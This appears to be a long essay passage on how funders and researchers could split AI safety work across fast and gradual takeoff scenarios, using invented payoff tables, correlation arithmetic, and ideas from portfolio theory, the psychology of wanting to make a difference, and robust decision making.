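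Work on fast takeoff scores higher in the table on the assumption that someone can find a project that removes 20% of the risk in a fast takeoff. Such a project may be hard to find for the same reason that the risk is high. Forethought expects a faster takeoff to carry a higher risk of AI takeover, mainly because defences that rely on weaker, trusted models would work less well. Such a defence might remove 30% of the risk in a gradual takeoff but only 10% in a fast one. Multiplying the average risk by the average share removed gives a cut of 7 points, but the true figure is 5.5. The projects that pay off more where the risk is higher are those whose effect doesn't fall as the danger grows, such as a test or agreement that people have prepared in advance.

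Need also depends on what everyone else is doing. *When to diversify?* applies the formula to people who invest money now in order to give it away later. It treats the covariance as an additional return:

*additional return = correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of good done per dollar*

If volatility is 30% a year for an AI company's shares and 15% for the good done per dollar, and the correlation between the two is 0.3, the additional return is about 1.35% a year. Those volatilities are invented, but the essay also finds that the effect could exceed 1% a year for some investments.

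The correlation can also be negative. The essay considers a risky company that makes up 30% of the money held by effective altruism donors. When the company does well, the other donors have plenty to give, so an extra dollar achieves less. When it fails, all the donors are short of money at once, as happened when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. A donor with broad aims should therefore avoid investments the others hold, while a donor devoted to one narrow cause might do better with a concentrated bet.

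Similarly, a research project does less good if it succeeds only when many other people's projects succeed too. Most safety projects would probably have a better chance of succeeding in a gradual takeoff, so an additional success there is worth less if it substitutes for the others, but more if it complements them, because there are more successes to combine it with.

*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* distinguishes hedging, which helps most in worlds that are otherwise going badly, from leveraging, which helps most in worlds that are going well. If fast takeoff is more dangerous, research that works only in a fast takeoff is a hedge, and research that works only in a gradual one is leverage. Removing a percentage point of risk is equally valuable in either world if the futures that follow are equally good, even though hedging sounds more prudent.

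Safety funders could also hedge directly by holding shares in AI companies, which would presumably rise sharply if takeoff were fast. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* argues against this on balance. Whether the hedge is worthwhile depends on how the value of money changes with AI progress, how volatile that progress is, and how closely available investments track it. In a very short takeoff, funders would also have little time to spend the gains.

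### Does early arrival make fast takeoff likelier?

Projects can also be correlated because the scenarios they prepare for are. Suppose a funder backs one project that works only if AI arrives early and another that works only if takeoff is fast. This looks like a spread across two different worries. Let each condition have a 50% chance, and let each project succeed 60% of the time when its condition holds. Then

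*chance of at least one success = 60% − 36% × chance that AI is both early and fast*

If early arrival and fast takeoff are independent, both happen 25% of the time, and at least one project succeeds 51% of the time. If early arrival always meant fast takeoff, at least one would succeed 42% of the time, no better than with two projects for the same scenario. If early arrival always meant gradual takeoff, the figure would be 60%. So the funder needs to know at least whether the correlation is positive or negative, and people disagree about that.

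In most of the forecasts considered here, early arrival goes with fast takeoff. Forethought argues that the same obstacles would both delay takeoff and slow it down. Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster, agrees in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that a slower takeoff would probably start later.

The best-known figures come from simulations in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 17% of all simulations, AI's improving judgment about which research to pursue was enough to make each doubling of research speed take less than 70% as long as the one before. The share was 35% among simulations in which AI could do the work of a company's best programmers by 2027. A funder who gave that early date a 20% chance and treated it as independent of the shrinking doubling times would put the chance of both at 3.4%. Using the 35% share instead gives 7%,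 so a project designed for that combination would be worth about twice as much as it seemed.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlation arises partly because some inputs strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that point, which is a real reason to expect it. But the forecasters also specified in advance that the inputs governing progress in coding and in research judgment were correlated, so the simulated result partly reflects that assumption. Shrinking doubling times also don't guarantee a takeoff of days or months. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 70% as long as the one before, three doublings would take a little over a year. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the model to include the training needed before software improvements take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

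Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, isn't sure that the sign of the correlation is right. He suggests that if AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power. The first methods to reach human level will probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for sudden improvement.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written by September 2023, makes that case more fully. It tries to reconstruct the thinking of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that shorter timelines seemed more likely to lead to a slower takeoff. The essay gives two main reasons. First, a long delay or a ban on large training runs would add to the stock of unused computing power. Second, only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all Western and mostly willing to talk about AI risk, so they might agree to go slowly.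 Neither of the people who wrote it was fully persuaded that this path was the safest. A commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes a model that suggests another way late arrival could go with fast takeoff. The model includes a gap in training requirements between AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The best guess for this gap was a factor of 10,000. If the gap is smaller and the final requirement stays the same, useful AI appears later and has less time to speed up research, so full automation also comes later. But the move from a fifth of tasks to all of them is then quick. This mostly concerns the run-up to takeoff as defined here, so it shows only that a single technical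 fact can both delay AI's arrival and speed up its progress.

Cotra points out that people with the shortest timelines tend to use the least demanding definition of human-level AI. They therefore date its arrival earlier, which makes their takeoffs look longer. A survey could show a correlation between early arrival and gradual takeoff even if everyone imagined the same course of events.

Early arrival probably makes fast takeoff somewhat more likely. The argument for this, that hard problems slow down both stages, is simple and doesn't require companies to coordinate. But the compute argument is plausible enough that nobody should plan as if early arrival and fast takeoff always go together.

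Other assumptions can link projects that seem unrelated. Suppose a funder backs an interpretability tool, a monitor that reads models' reasoning and a training fix, all tuned to today's architecture. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that AI researchers replace that architecture, in which case all three projects fail. Otherwise, each has an independent 50% chance of working. Each project therefore has a 30% chance of success overall. A funder who assumed the three were independent because they belong to different research areas would put the chance of at least one success at 66%, but it is actually 52.5%.

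Forecasts can be linked in the same way. The AI Futures Project estimated when AI will fully automate coding by extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can do, from how much it speeds up programmers, and from company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three feed into the same model, and the same people guessed many of the inputs, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be. The forecasters also say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

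### Estimating the correlations

For a pair of projects, a funder who normally asks how likely B is to work should also ask just one more question, which is how likely B is to work given that A has worked. In the paired example, the answer is 60% for two gradual-takeoff projects, 30% for two general ones, and 0% for one gradual-takeoff and one fast-takeoff project. Multiplying this answer by A's own 30% chance of success gives the chance that both succeed, which the funder can use to calculate the chance that at least one does. Asking people to explain any difference between their two answers should also reveal the assumption that the projects share.

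Larger portfolios need a more systematic method. *When to diversify?* compares three: applying the formula to estimates of each volatility and correlation, working through a few scenarios by hand, and simulating many scenarios. It recommends the formula for quick estimates. Simulation can capture more, but it makes bad assumptions harder to spot.

The essay also warns against relying on two scenarios, because they generally can't reproduce all the averages, variances and covariances at once. The payoff tables used here have this limitation, since their only columns are fast and gradual. Any two projects whose payoffs vary at all between the columns are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively. A and C, for example, have a perfect negative correlation, although C's payoff hardly changes between the two speeds. Adding early and late arrival, or small steps and large jumps, would allow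 intermediate correlations but require many more guesses.

Researchers could replace some of the guesses with measurements by running several safety methods on the same collection of models with planted faults and recording which faults every method misses. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. On a set of 56 models, the size of AuditBench, both checks would miss about two faults if their misses were independent and about eleven if they were perfectly correlated, a difference large enough to notice. Varying how the models were trained would also help, since that changed which tools worked in AuditBench.

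Such tests can't establish a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in ten billion. Even a shared weakness that appears in 1% of cases would probably not show up among 56 models. And if all the models come from one generation, testing them can't show what happens when a capability jump makes every method fail at once. Repeating the test across pairs of weak and strong models would give some indication if the gap between them were wide.

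Nobody appears to have measured how the payoffs of real safety projects vary together across takeoff speeds. For now these correlations are matters of judgment, like Dung and Mai's ratings of failure modes, and *When to diversify?* describes estimates of correlation with future need as highly uncertain. A funder can still ask whether two projects are substitutes or complements. That is usually easier to judge than a correlation, and it determines whether a positive correlation helps or hurts.

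## Should every project be robust, or only the field as a whole?

A funder who wants to be ready for both fast and gradual takeoff can back projects that each work at both speeds, or a mixture of projects that each work at only one. The mixture is often better whichever takeoff happens, but this depends on how much less useful a project becomes when it has to work at both speeds, and on whether the field gets the proportions of the mixture roughly right.

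### Three projects and three rules

Suppose a field can spend its whole budget on one of three projects or split it among them. Project X, such as a procedure for vetting a new model in three days, helps only if takeoff is fast. Project Y, such as a study that follows each generation of models for years, helps only if takeoff is gradual. Project Z helps a little in both cases. The payoffs are invented and proportional to spending, so half the budget earns half of a project's payoff.

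| Choice | Payoff if fast | Payoff if gradual | Expected payoff at equal odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% X, 60% Y | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 60% X, 40% Y | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Someone who maximises expected value would never choose Z. If *p* is the probability of fast takeoff, X is worth 6*p* and Y is worth 4(1 − *p*). Both are worth 2.4 when *p* is 40%. X is worth more than 2.4 at higher probabilities and Y at lower ones, so at least one of them is always worth more than Z, which is worth 2 whatever the probability.

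A more cautious funder might choose whatever does best in its worst case. If the funder has to pick a single project, that is Z, since X and Y can each achieve nothing. But putting 40% of the budget into X and 60% into Y yields 2.4 at either speed, from X if takeoff is fast and from Y if it is gradual. This is more than Z yields at either speed, so the mix is the better choice whatever the probabilities, even though neither project in it works at both speeds.

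The third rule is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available payoff. That payoff is 6 if takeoff is fast and 4 if it is gradual. Putting 60% on X and 40% on Y leaves the field 2.4 short in either case, and no other split has a smaller maximum shortfall. Z alone can fall short by 4.

Wiblin (2026) reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that Ord counts minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes people make about timelines. Ord means the feeling of having wasted years on a project that AI suddenly made obsolete, which doesn't show that the project was a bad bet. Regret in the table is a difference between payoffs rather than a feeling, but his objection still has some force. If fast takeoff has only a 10% chance, the 60/40 mix has an expected value of 1.8, half what the field would get from putting everything on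 Y, so anyone with good reason to believe that probability would lose a lot of expected value by ignoring it.

### What a general project has to beat

There is a quick way to check whether a general project is worth funding. Matching Z's payoff of 2 in a fast takeoff takes a third of the budget, spent on X. Matching it in a gradual takeoff takes half the budget, spent on Y. That adds up to five sixths, so the field could match Z at both speeds and have a sixth of its budget left over. In general, no mix of X and Y can match a general project at both speeds if

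*payoff if fast ÷ 6 + payoff if gradual ÷ 4 > 1*

Suppose researchers improve Z until it pays 4 in a fast takeoff and 3 in a gradual one. The sum is now about 1.42, so the project passes easily. Its expected value is 3 + *p*, which is higher than Y's if the chance of fast takeoff is above 20% and higher than X's if it is below 60%, so the improved Z is the best choice between those limits. Someone who is sure of the speed should still specialise. At a 10% chance of fast takeoff, Y is worth 3.6 and the improved Z only 3.1.

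Even with this much better project, there is still a case for some specialised work. Spending 80% of the budget on the improved Z and 20% on Y yields 3.2 at both speeds, while the improved Z alone yields 3 in its worst case. Spending 80% on the improved Z and 20% on X reduces the largest regret to 1.6, from 2 for the improved Z alone.

A general project is most likely to pass when the same product works unchanged at both takeoff speeds, as a set of difficult test tasks that people have already timed might. It is more likely to fail when it has to compromise between them. For example, a monitoring tool that is quick enough to run every three days and thorough enough for a yearly audit may end up mediocre at both jobs.

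### If effort doesn't divide neatly

The case against Z assumes that the field can divide its effort as finely as it likes. If X achieves nothing until it has half the budget, the 40/60 mix yields nothing in a fast takeoff. An even split would still yield 3 if takeoff is fast and 2 if it is gradual, so it does at least as well as Z. But if X and Y each need 60% of the budget, the field can't do both, and only Z yields anything at both speeds. A team of five often can't spread its effort over several projects the way a field of a thousand researchers usually can.

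The budget also has to be split about right, because the mix beats Z at both speeds only if X gets between a third and half of the money. If X gets 80% because it is fashionable, the field achieves only 0.8 in a gradual takeoff, and a cautious funder would do better with Z. Nobody controls the whole field's budget, and Ord has said that it is hard to know what is in the full portfolio. This is probably the best argument for general projects that look mediocre on paper, since they still work when other people have misjudged the split.

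The example so far assumes that each unit of effort achieves as much as the last. Suppose instead that the payoff grows with the square root of effort, so that a quarter of the budget achieves half the full payoff. The 40/60 mix now yields 3.8 in a fast takeoff and 3.1 in a gradual one, well above Z. Someone who maximises expected value should then diversify too. If fast takeoff has a 25% chance, the best split between X and Y is 20/80, with an expected value of 3.35, compared with 3 for spending the whole budget on Y.

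Diminishing returns also strengthen the case for Z, because its first few researchers may achieve more than the last few on X or Y. If the square root applies to each project separately and fast takeoff has a 40% chance, the best mix is 37% on X, 37% on Y and 26% on Z. That mix has an expected value of 3.9, compared with 3.4 for the best mix of X and Y alone. The square root exaggerates this effect, because it makes the first hour on any new project extremely productive, while real projects have start-up costs. Still, a general project with a low average payoff can be worth staffing with a small team.

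### Different teams, different assumptions

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for early AI with preparing for late AI. Because the work that helps with each may be quite different, he leaned towards "a portfolio of separate efforts" over a single strategy meant to handle both. He also argued that specialised work can achieve more. People preparing for early AI may do well to make assumptions about what it will be like, so that they solve at least some cases, while people with more time can look for a comprehensive solution. Similarly, a team preparing for a fast takeoff could assume that the takeoff will start from today's architecture, and so could run its experiments on today's models.

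He drew the line between early and late where he thought the best strategies would start to differ. For takeoff speed, that suggests asking what people would have time to do. A takeoff long enough for three full training runs calls for different preparation from one too short for any, even if both last less than a year. Cotton-Barratt argues more generally, in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, that an uncertainty nobody is trying to change still matters if people would do different work depending on the answer. He lists how fast or discontinuous progress will be among the uncertainties about AI.

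Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that different teams should work under different assumptions because nobody knows how advanced AI systems will be designed. For example, teams that expect these systems to closely resemble present ones have reason to test current systems, while teams that doubt this have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or look for safer designs. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She thought the controversial theoretical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

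Covering a neglected assumption isn't enough to justify a project if the assumption is very unlikely to hold. In the logarithmic model described earlier, a scenario that is a tenth as likely as another deserves about a tenth as much effort, other things being equal. If it gets less than that, Krakovna's argument applies. If it already gets more, further work on it is a poor use of people, however unusual the approach. A field can also be varied in the ways she describes while every team's plan still depends on takeoff lasting years, so it would help if each team stated how long a takeoff its plan requires.

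Ord recommends much the same division of labour for timelines. In Wiblin's summary, Ord thinks governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but not every individual has to prepare for every date. People who can achieve something now should carry on. People with a rare chance to build an institution, or to rise to an influential position over ten years, shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone else bet on it too.

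Ord supposes that a slow project would achieve ten times as much as the quick alternative if there were time to finish it. Even if the risk of AI arriving first halves the slow project's expected value, it is still worth five times as much as the quick one. His example is Giving What We Can, which he founded with MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity and which now has more than 10,000 members. Most new organisations do much less well, so the tenfold figure should be an average that includes the failures.

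### Does fast-takeoff work transfer?

The payoff table assumes that X is useless in a gradual takeoff and Y is useless in a fast one. Real projects usually transfer to some extent. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt expects work aimed at early AI to transfer pretty well if AI arrives late, and generally not to do much harm there. He thinks transfer in the other direction tends to look worse in practice. He gave no data for this, and he was writing about when AI arrives, not how fast takeoff is.

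If the same were true of speed, the case for X would be much stronger. Suppose X is worth 2 in a gradual takeoff instead of 0, and Y is still worth nothing in a fast one. X would then match Z in a gradual takeoff and be worth three times as much as Z in a fast one. X would also have a higher expected value than Y whenever the chance of a fast takeoff was above 25%, instead of 40%.

Work aimed at a fast takeoff may also pay off in a gradual one, because anything ready before a fast takeoff would also be ready before a gradual one. A control system that a company has already tested, or a procedure for checking AI-written research, would be useful in the first weeks of any takeoff. Forethought also points out that direct work on scenarios where AI arrives early builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AI arrives late.

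But a tool that keeps working in a gradual takeoff may still do little good there. If companies would have built an equally good tool in the second year of a ten-year takeoff, having it from the start prevents harm only during the first year or so. A tool tuned to today's architecture may also stop working long before the ten years are over. X's payoff in a gradual takeoff is therefore probably above zero, but perhaps not by much.

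Transfer in the other direction depends partly on when takeoff starts. A treaty that takes six years to negotiate will come too late for a takeoff that starts in three years and lasts ten weeks. If the same ten-week takeoff starts in eight years, the treaty may be the most useful thing anyone has prepared for it. A slow project is specific to gradual takeoff only if it needs takeoff itself to be long. For example, a study might compare models over several years of takeoff. The asymmetry Greenblatt describes for dates is probably weaker for speed, because many projects that take years would help in a fast takeoff that started late enough.

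It also matters whether an unfinished project has any value. If AI systems can continue an unfinished research agenda, as *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues, some research meant for a gradual takeoff also has a payoff in a fast one. If Y's payoff in a fast takeoff were 1 instead of 0, the best guaranteed payoff from mixing X and Y would rise from 2.4 to about 2.7. A half-negotiated treaty or a half-trained reviewer is much harder to hand over to an AI system than a research agenda.

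Work on fast takeoff can also do harm. A commenter replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early AI to justify building frontier systems, which pushes the frontier forward. Another commenter doubted that such justifications affect what the companies do. A safety team that builds better research agents for use in a fast takeoff could also push the frontier forward. Work on fast takeoff could damage credibility as well. Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early AI grew too large and sounded too confident, it could look silly when AI didn't arrive on schedule, and make it harder to get attention for the likelier case of late AI. A loud campaign about ten-week takeoffs could have the same effect if takeoff lasted ten years.

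Even if X does moderate harm, though, a mix of X and Y can still yield more than Z. If putting the whole budget on X would do 1 unit of harm in a gradual takeoff, spending 36% on X and 64% on Y would still yield about 2.2 units whether takeoff was fast or gradual. The harm would have to reach 2 units before the best mix yielded no more than Z.

### Which work should come first?

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord imagines a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town does nothing else and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

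Ord's example is about when the volcano erupts, whereas takeoff speed is more like how fast the lava moves. If the lava would reach the town within an hour, only a plan made beforehand can help, but if it would take a month, people could still dig a trench after the eruption. This is a good reason to make the evacuation plan first, unless digging the trench requires machines that take six months to deliver.

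The same argument applies to research. Only a gradual takeoff gives people time to see what is happening and change course. But how much this favours doing X first depends on what later work can replace. Suppose the field has one full budget to spend before takeoff and gets a second, to spend on Y, only if takeoff is gradual. The table shows how likely fast takeoff has to be before X is the better choice for the first budget.

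| What later work on Y can do | X first (fast, gradual) | Y first (fast, gradual) | X first is better if the chance of fast takeoff is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds as much as early work | 6, 4 | 0, 8 | 40% |
| It adds less if early work came first (square root) | 6, 4 | 0, 5.7 | 22% |
| It replaces early work completely | 6, 4 | 0, 4 | 0% |
| It achieves nothing unless early work came first | 6, 0 | 0, 8 | 57% |

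In the first row, being able to change course makes no difference. Y would have earned 4 from each of the two budgets, so the field loses as much by delaying it as it would have without a second budget. Changing course helps only if later work can make up for some of what the field didn't do earlier. If later work can make up for all of it, X should come first, however unlikely fast takeoff is.

Long lead times are a reason not to put X first, because if Y has to start before takeoff, delaying it gives up everything it could have achieved. A study that compares generations of models, for example, needs measurements of today's models, which companies may no longer offer in five years. Forethought makes the same point about late AI, arguing that it is often useful to start on some strategies now. Its examples include building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take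 a long time, and supporting politicians in junior offices who might later reach more influential ones.

A field can often hedge by starting slow projects on a small scale. Recording how today's models behave takes far less effort than analysing the records, so a few researchers could do the recording while most work on fast takeoff. If takeoff turned out to be gradual, others could then analyse the records.

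Switching also uses up resources. In the case where later work can completely replace early work, suppose retraining takes a quarter of the second budget. Doing X first then yields 3 in a gradual takeoff instead of 4. X should still come first unless the chance of fast takeoff is below about 14%. Switching could use up much more if people needed years of training, or if they took a long time to realise that takeoff was gradual.

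Preparing for the urgent case first and switching later also works less well for uncertainty about takeoff speed than for uncertainty about when AI will arrive. Each year that AI doesn't arrive gives people who prepared for early AI a reason to move on to other work. But a year without takeoff is little evidence of how long takeoff will last once it begins. People preparing for a fast takeoff could therefore continue until it started, and never begin the slow work of preparing for a gradual one. The field should decide in advance how much effort to put into work with long lead times, instead of waiting for evidence about speed.

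### Who should do what?

When two people divide work between fast and gradual takeoff, the result depends on who takes which project. Suppose project X helps only in a fast takeoff and project Y only in a gradual one. An engineer would achieve 6 units of useful work on X or 4 on Y, while a policy specialist would achieve 2 on X or 4 on Y. If each spends half their time on each project, together they achieve 4 whichever takeoff happens. If the engineer works only on X and the policy specialist only on Y, they achieve 6 in a fast takeoff and still achieve 4 in a gradual one. If they swap projects, they achieve only 2 in a fast takeoff, even though one person is still working on each project.

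Career stage matters as well as skill. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the careers writer Benjamin Todd argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage. The official may be able to get an emergency plan approved this year, which the graduate can't do, but the graduate may have more to gain from several years of training. If takeoff is still some years away, that training could prepare the graduate for either a fast or a gradual one.

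Researchers who already have a specialism should account for the time they would lose by leaving it. Suppose fast and gradual takeoff are equally likely, and a researcher on Y would need two years of retraining to work on X. Counting only work done before takeoff, staying on Y has an expected value of 2. Switching to X would have an expected value of 3 if it needed no retraining. Losing two years reduces that to 2.4 if takeoff is ten years away and to 1 if it is three years away, so switching is worthwhile only if takeoff is more than six years away. New researchers have no specialism to give up, so recruiting them to work on whichever takeoff speed the field neglects is usually easier than persuading established researchers to move.

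Funders should look at what the whole field is doing before they balance their own grants. Suppose that in a field of 100 researchers, other funders support 20 on X and 70 on Y, and one more funder can support the remaining 10. If it uses the 40/60 mix for its own grants, the field ends up with 24 on X and 76 on Y, and achieves only 1.44 in a fast takeoff. If it supports 10 people on X, the field achieves 1.8 in a fast takeoff and 2.8 in a gradual one. This improves the field's worst case by a quarter, even though the funder's grants look like a reckless bet on one speed when viewed alone.

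With constant returns, a funder who cares only about expected value can ignore what others do, because the next researcher on X always adds the same amount. With diminishing returns, the balance between X and Y matters to this funder too. If payoffs grow with the square root of the number of researchers and fast takeoff has a 40% chance, the next researcher in that field is worth nearly twice as much on X as on Y.

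Funders who disagree about takeoff speed can both expect more from funding different projects than from compromising on a general one. Suppose two funders each control half of the budget, and one gives fast takeoff a 70% chance while the other gives it 20%. If both fund Z, the general project, each expects a payoff of 2. If the first funds X and the second funds Y, the field achieves 3 in a fast takeoff and 2 in a gradual one, so the first funder expects 2.7 and the second expects 2.2.

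This works only if funders roughly know each other's plans. If 20 researchers work on X and 80 on Y, and three funders each move 20 people from Y to X to fill the gap, the field ends up with 80 on X and 20 on Y. One way to diversify, which Krakovna mentions, is to filter grant proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery. But if nine in ten good proposals assume a gradual takeoff, about nine in ten winners of a single lottery will too. A funder could instead set a separate budget and lottery for each takeoff speed, as long as it published the budgets so that other funders didn't rush to fill the same gap.

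## Do appeals to robustness hide a reluctance to choose?

Comparing a general project's payoffs at each takeoff speed can show whether it is worth funding. It is easier to skip the comparison and say that the work will be useful whatever happens. That conclusion may be sound, but it can also let people avoid deciding which takeoff to prepare for and what to stop doing.

### What "useful in every scenario" rules out

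Almost any safety research would do some good whether takeoff is fast or gradual. Interpretability, evaluations and control all would, but so would a better textbook or one more conference. Robustness in this weak sense, meaning some value in each scenario, makes a project worth considering. But a funder with money for one proposal in ten can't use it to choose among them, because the other nine would probably be useful in every scenario too.

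In an online discussion of takeoff speed, one commenter showed how much a funder could lose by choosing a plan because it works at any speed. Suppose gradual takeoff has an 80% chance. One plan has a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe if takeoff is gradual and no chance if it is fast. Another has a 5% chance at either speed. Overall, the first plan has a 40% chance of success and the second has 5%, so a funder who chooses the second for its robustness gives up seven eighths of the chance of preventing catastrophe. The first plan is better as long as gradual takeoff is more than 10% likely.

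The commenter made up these figures to answer someone who suspected that people were planning for a gradual takeoff because a fast one looked hopeless. That suspicion deserves an answer, since people can also avoid a hard choice by settling on the comfortable scenario. But putting effort where it can achieve the most isn't wishful thinking, provided the 80% is a realistic estimate.

### Suspicious convergence

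Claims of robustness also suit people who want to keep doing what they already do. Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, illustrated the problem with an opera lover named Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too.

Eleanor should be suspicious, because the best option for one purpose is rarely the best for another, even when options that are good for one tend to be good for the other. Fast runners tend to throw well, but the best sprinter is unlikely to be the best discus thrower. Top athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Luck matters too, since among the many people who sprint nearly as well as the champion, at least one will probably throw better.

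Suppose a research field has 100 possible projects, and their payoffs in fast and gradual takeoff follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The project with the highest payoff in a fast takeoff has only about a one in ten chance of also having the highest payoff in a gradual one. The chance is higher if there are fewer projects, if the two payoffs are more closely correlated, or if a handful of projects are far better than the rest. It is therefore believable that a good project would do pretty well at both speeds, but the claim that it is the best at both needs strong evidence.

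Lewis was especially wary of people who learn something important and then change nothing. For example, some people came to believe that the far future matters most and concluded that the best way to help it was to keep giving to global poverty charities. They dismissed direct efforts to improve the far future as too speculative, but didn't check whether the long-term benefits of fighting poverty were less speculative. Others made the same argument for animal welfare work. The projects they recommended to help the far future were usually the ones people already recommended to help animals, although the best projects for the two purposes were probably different.

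An interpretability researcher who becomes convinced that takeoff will be fast could make the same mistake. There may be good reasons to stay in interpretability, but the tools most likely to help in a fast takeoff are those that can be rerun on a new model quickly and with few resources. A researcher who keeps mapping one current model in detail, and now calls the work robust, is giving a new justification for the same project.

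None of this shows that such a researcher is wrong. Lewis pointed out that a biased person can still have a sound argument, and that people can trade accusations of bias forever. He also admitted that he had made suspicious arguments for global poverty work, and doubted that his decision to stay in medicine reflected its merits.

### Wanting to have helped

People may also favour robust projects because they can't bear the thought of achieving nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes wanting the world to go well from wanting to make a difference oneself. The two desires usually lead to the same choices, but they can lead to different ones when a person dislikes taking risks with their own contribution.

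Suppose a donor is choosing between two charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good. Giving everything to one leaves a 50% chance of achieving nothing, while splitting the money could cut that to 25%. If one charity does more good per dollar on average, however, splitting the money comforts the donor but is expected to help other people less than giving it all to that charity.

The table adapts one of the paper's examples to takeoff speed, using invented numbers. As in earlier examples, the chance of catastrophe without the funder's help is 50% if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is gradual.

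| What the funder supports | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if fast | Chance if gradual | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| A general project | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| A project for fast takeoff | 72% | 80% | 76% |

The general project is certain to add 10 percentage points. The project for fast takeoff adds either 22 points or nothing, so a funder who dreads making no difference will choose the general one. But the project for fast takeoff gives the world a better chance on average. It also leaves the world better off in the more dangerous scenario, so even a very cautious funder should prefer it if they are worried about the world rather than their own record.

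Groups can do even worse. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe and a risky way to save lives. The safe way is certain to save two people but also does a little harm. The risky way saves either four people or nobody, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will succeed, so together they are certain to save four people and do no harm. If each is cautious enough about their own contribution, both will choose the safe way, which also saves four people in total but does harm. Two funders may be making the same mistake if they both choose a general project when one could prepare for fast takeoff and the other for gradual takeoff.

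Greaves and colleagues argue only that these kinds of caution aren't purely benevolent, not that it is immoral to want to make a difference. They also concede that the argument from cases like Rio and Renzo isn't watertight. Someone might reasonably want a life that feels meaningful, and anyone who maximises the average difference they make avoids the problem. The evidence that many donors think this way is anecdotal, and the paper doesn't study safety researchers. It identifies a motive to watch for, but people who fund general projects don't necessarily have it.

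### When nobody can trust the probabilities

The comparison between 40% and 5% assumes an 80% chance of gradual takeoff, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. No one has ever observed a takeoff, and well-informed forecasters disagree. So it can be reasonable to look for a choice that holds up across a range of probabilities.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it when the future is too hard to predict for ordinary decision analysis. Analysts run each proposed strategy through a model many times, under different assumptions, to find the conditions in which it fails. They use the results to design better strategies, then show decision-makers the trade-offs of each. *Supporting Climate-Related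 Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

In this method, a strategy is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of plausible futures. That is much more demanding than having some value in every scenario, though the strategy doesn't have to be the best in all of them.

An early application compared four climate policies: doing nothing, taxing carbon, subsidising cleaner technology, and combining the tax with the subsidy. Lempert and a colleague used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to test the policies in 1,611 possible futures. Doing nothing and subsidies alone consistently did worse than the other two. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology faced few obstacles, and the combination did best otherwise. The researchers then searched by computer for futures that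 would overturn this conclusion and found none. The method thus ruled out two of the four policies and showed when the preferred one, the combination, would do worse than the tax alone.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses a similar method to combine several economic models of climate change without deciding how likely each is to be right. The result favours faster cuts in emissions, so the appeal to robustness led to a definite choice.

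Theories of imprecise probability offer another way to handle the doubt, by letting people use a range instead of a single number. Suppose we can say only that the chance of gradual takeoff is between 30% and 90%. The commenter's first plan then has between a 15% and a 45% chance of preventing catastrophe, compared with 5% for the second. The first plan does better throughout the range, so it is robust to doubts about the probabilities even though it fails completely in a fast takeoff.

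The choice is harder if the range extends below 10%, where the second plan becomes better. Greaves and colleagues describe a rule for such cases:

*score = (1 − α) × highest expected value + α × lowest expected value*

Here α measures pessimism, from 0 for someone who looks only at the best end of the range to 1 for someone who looks only at the worst. If the chance of gradual takeoff could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, the first plan's expected chance of success runs from 2.5% to 40%, and the second plan's is always 5%. The second plan scores higher only if α is above 0.93. So doubt about the probabilities can justify the plan that works in either kind of takeoff, but in this example only if the range is very wide and the person choosing is extremely pessimistic.

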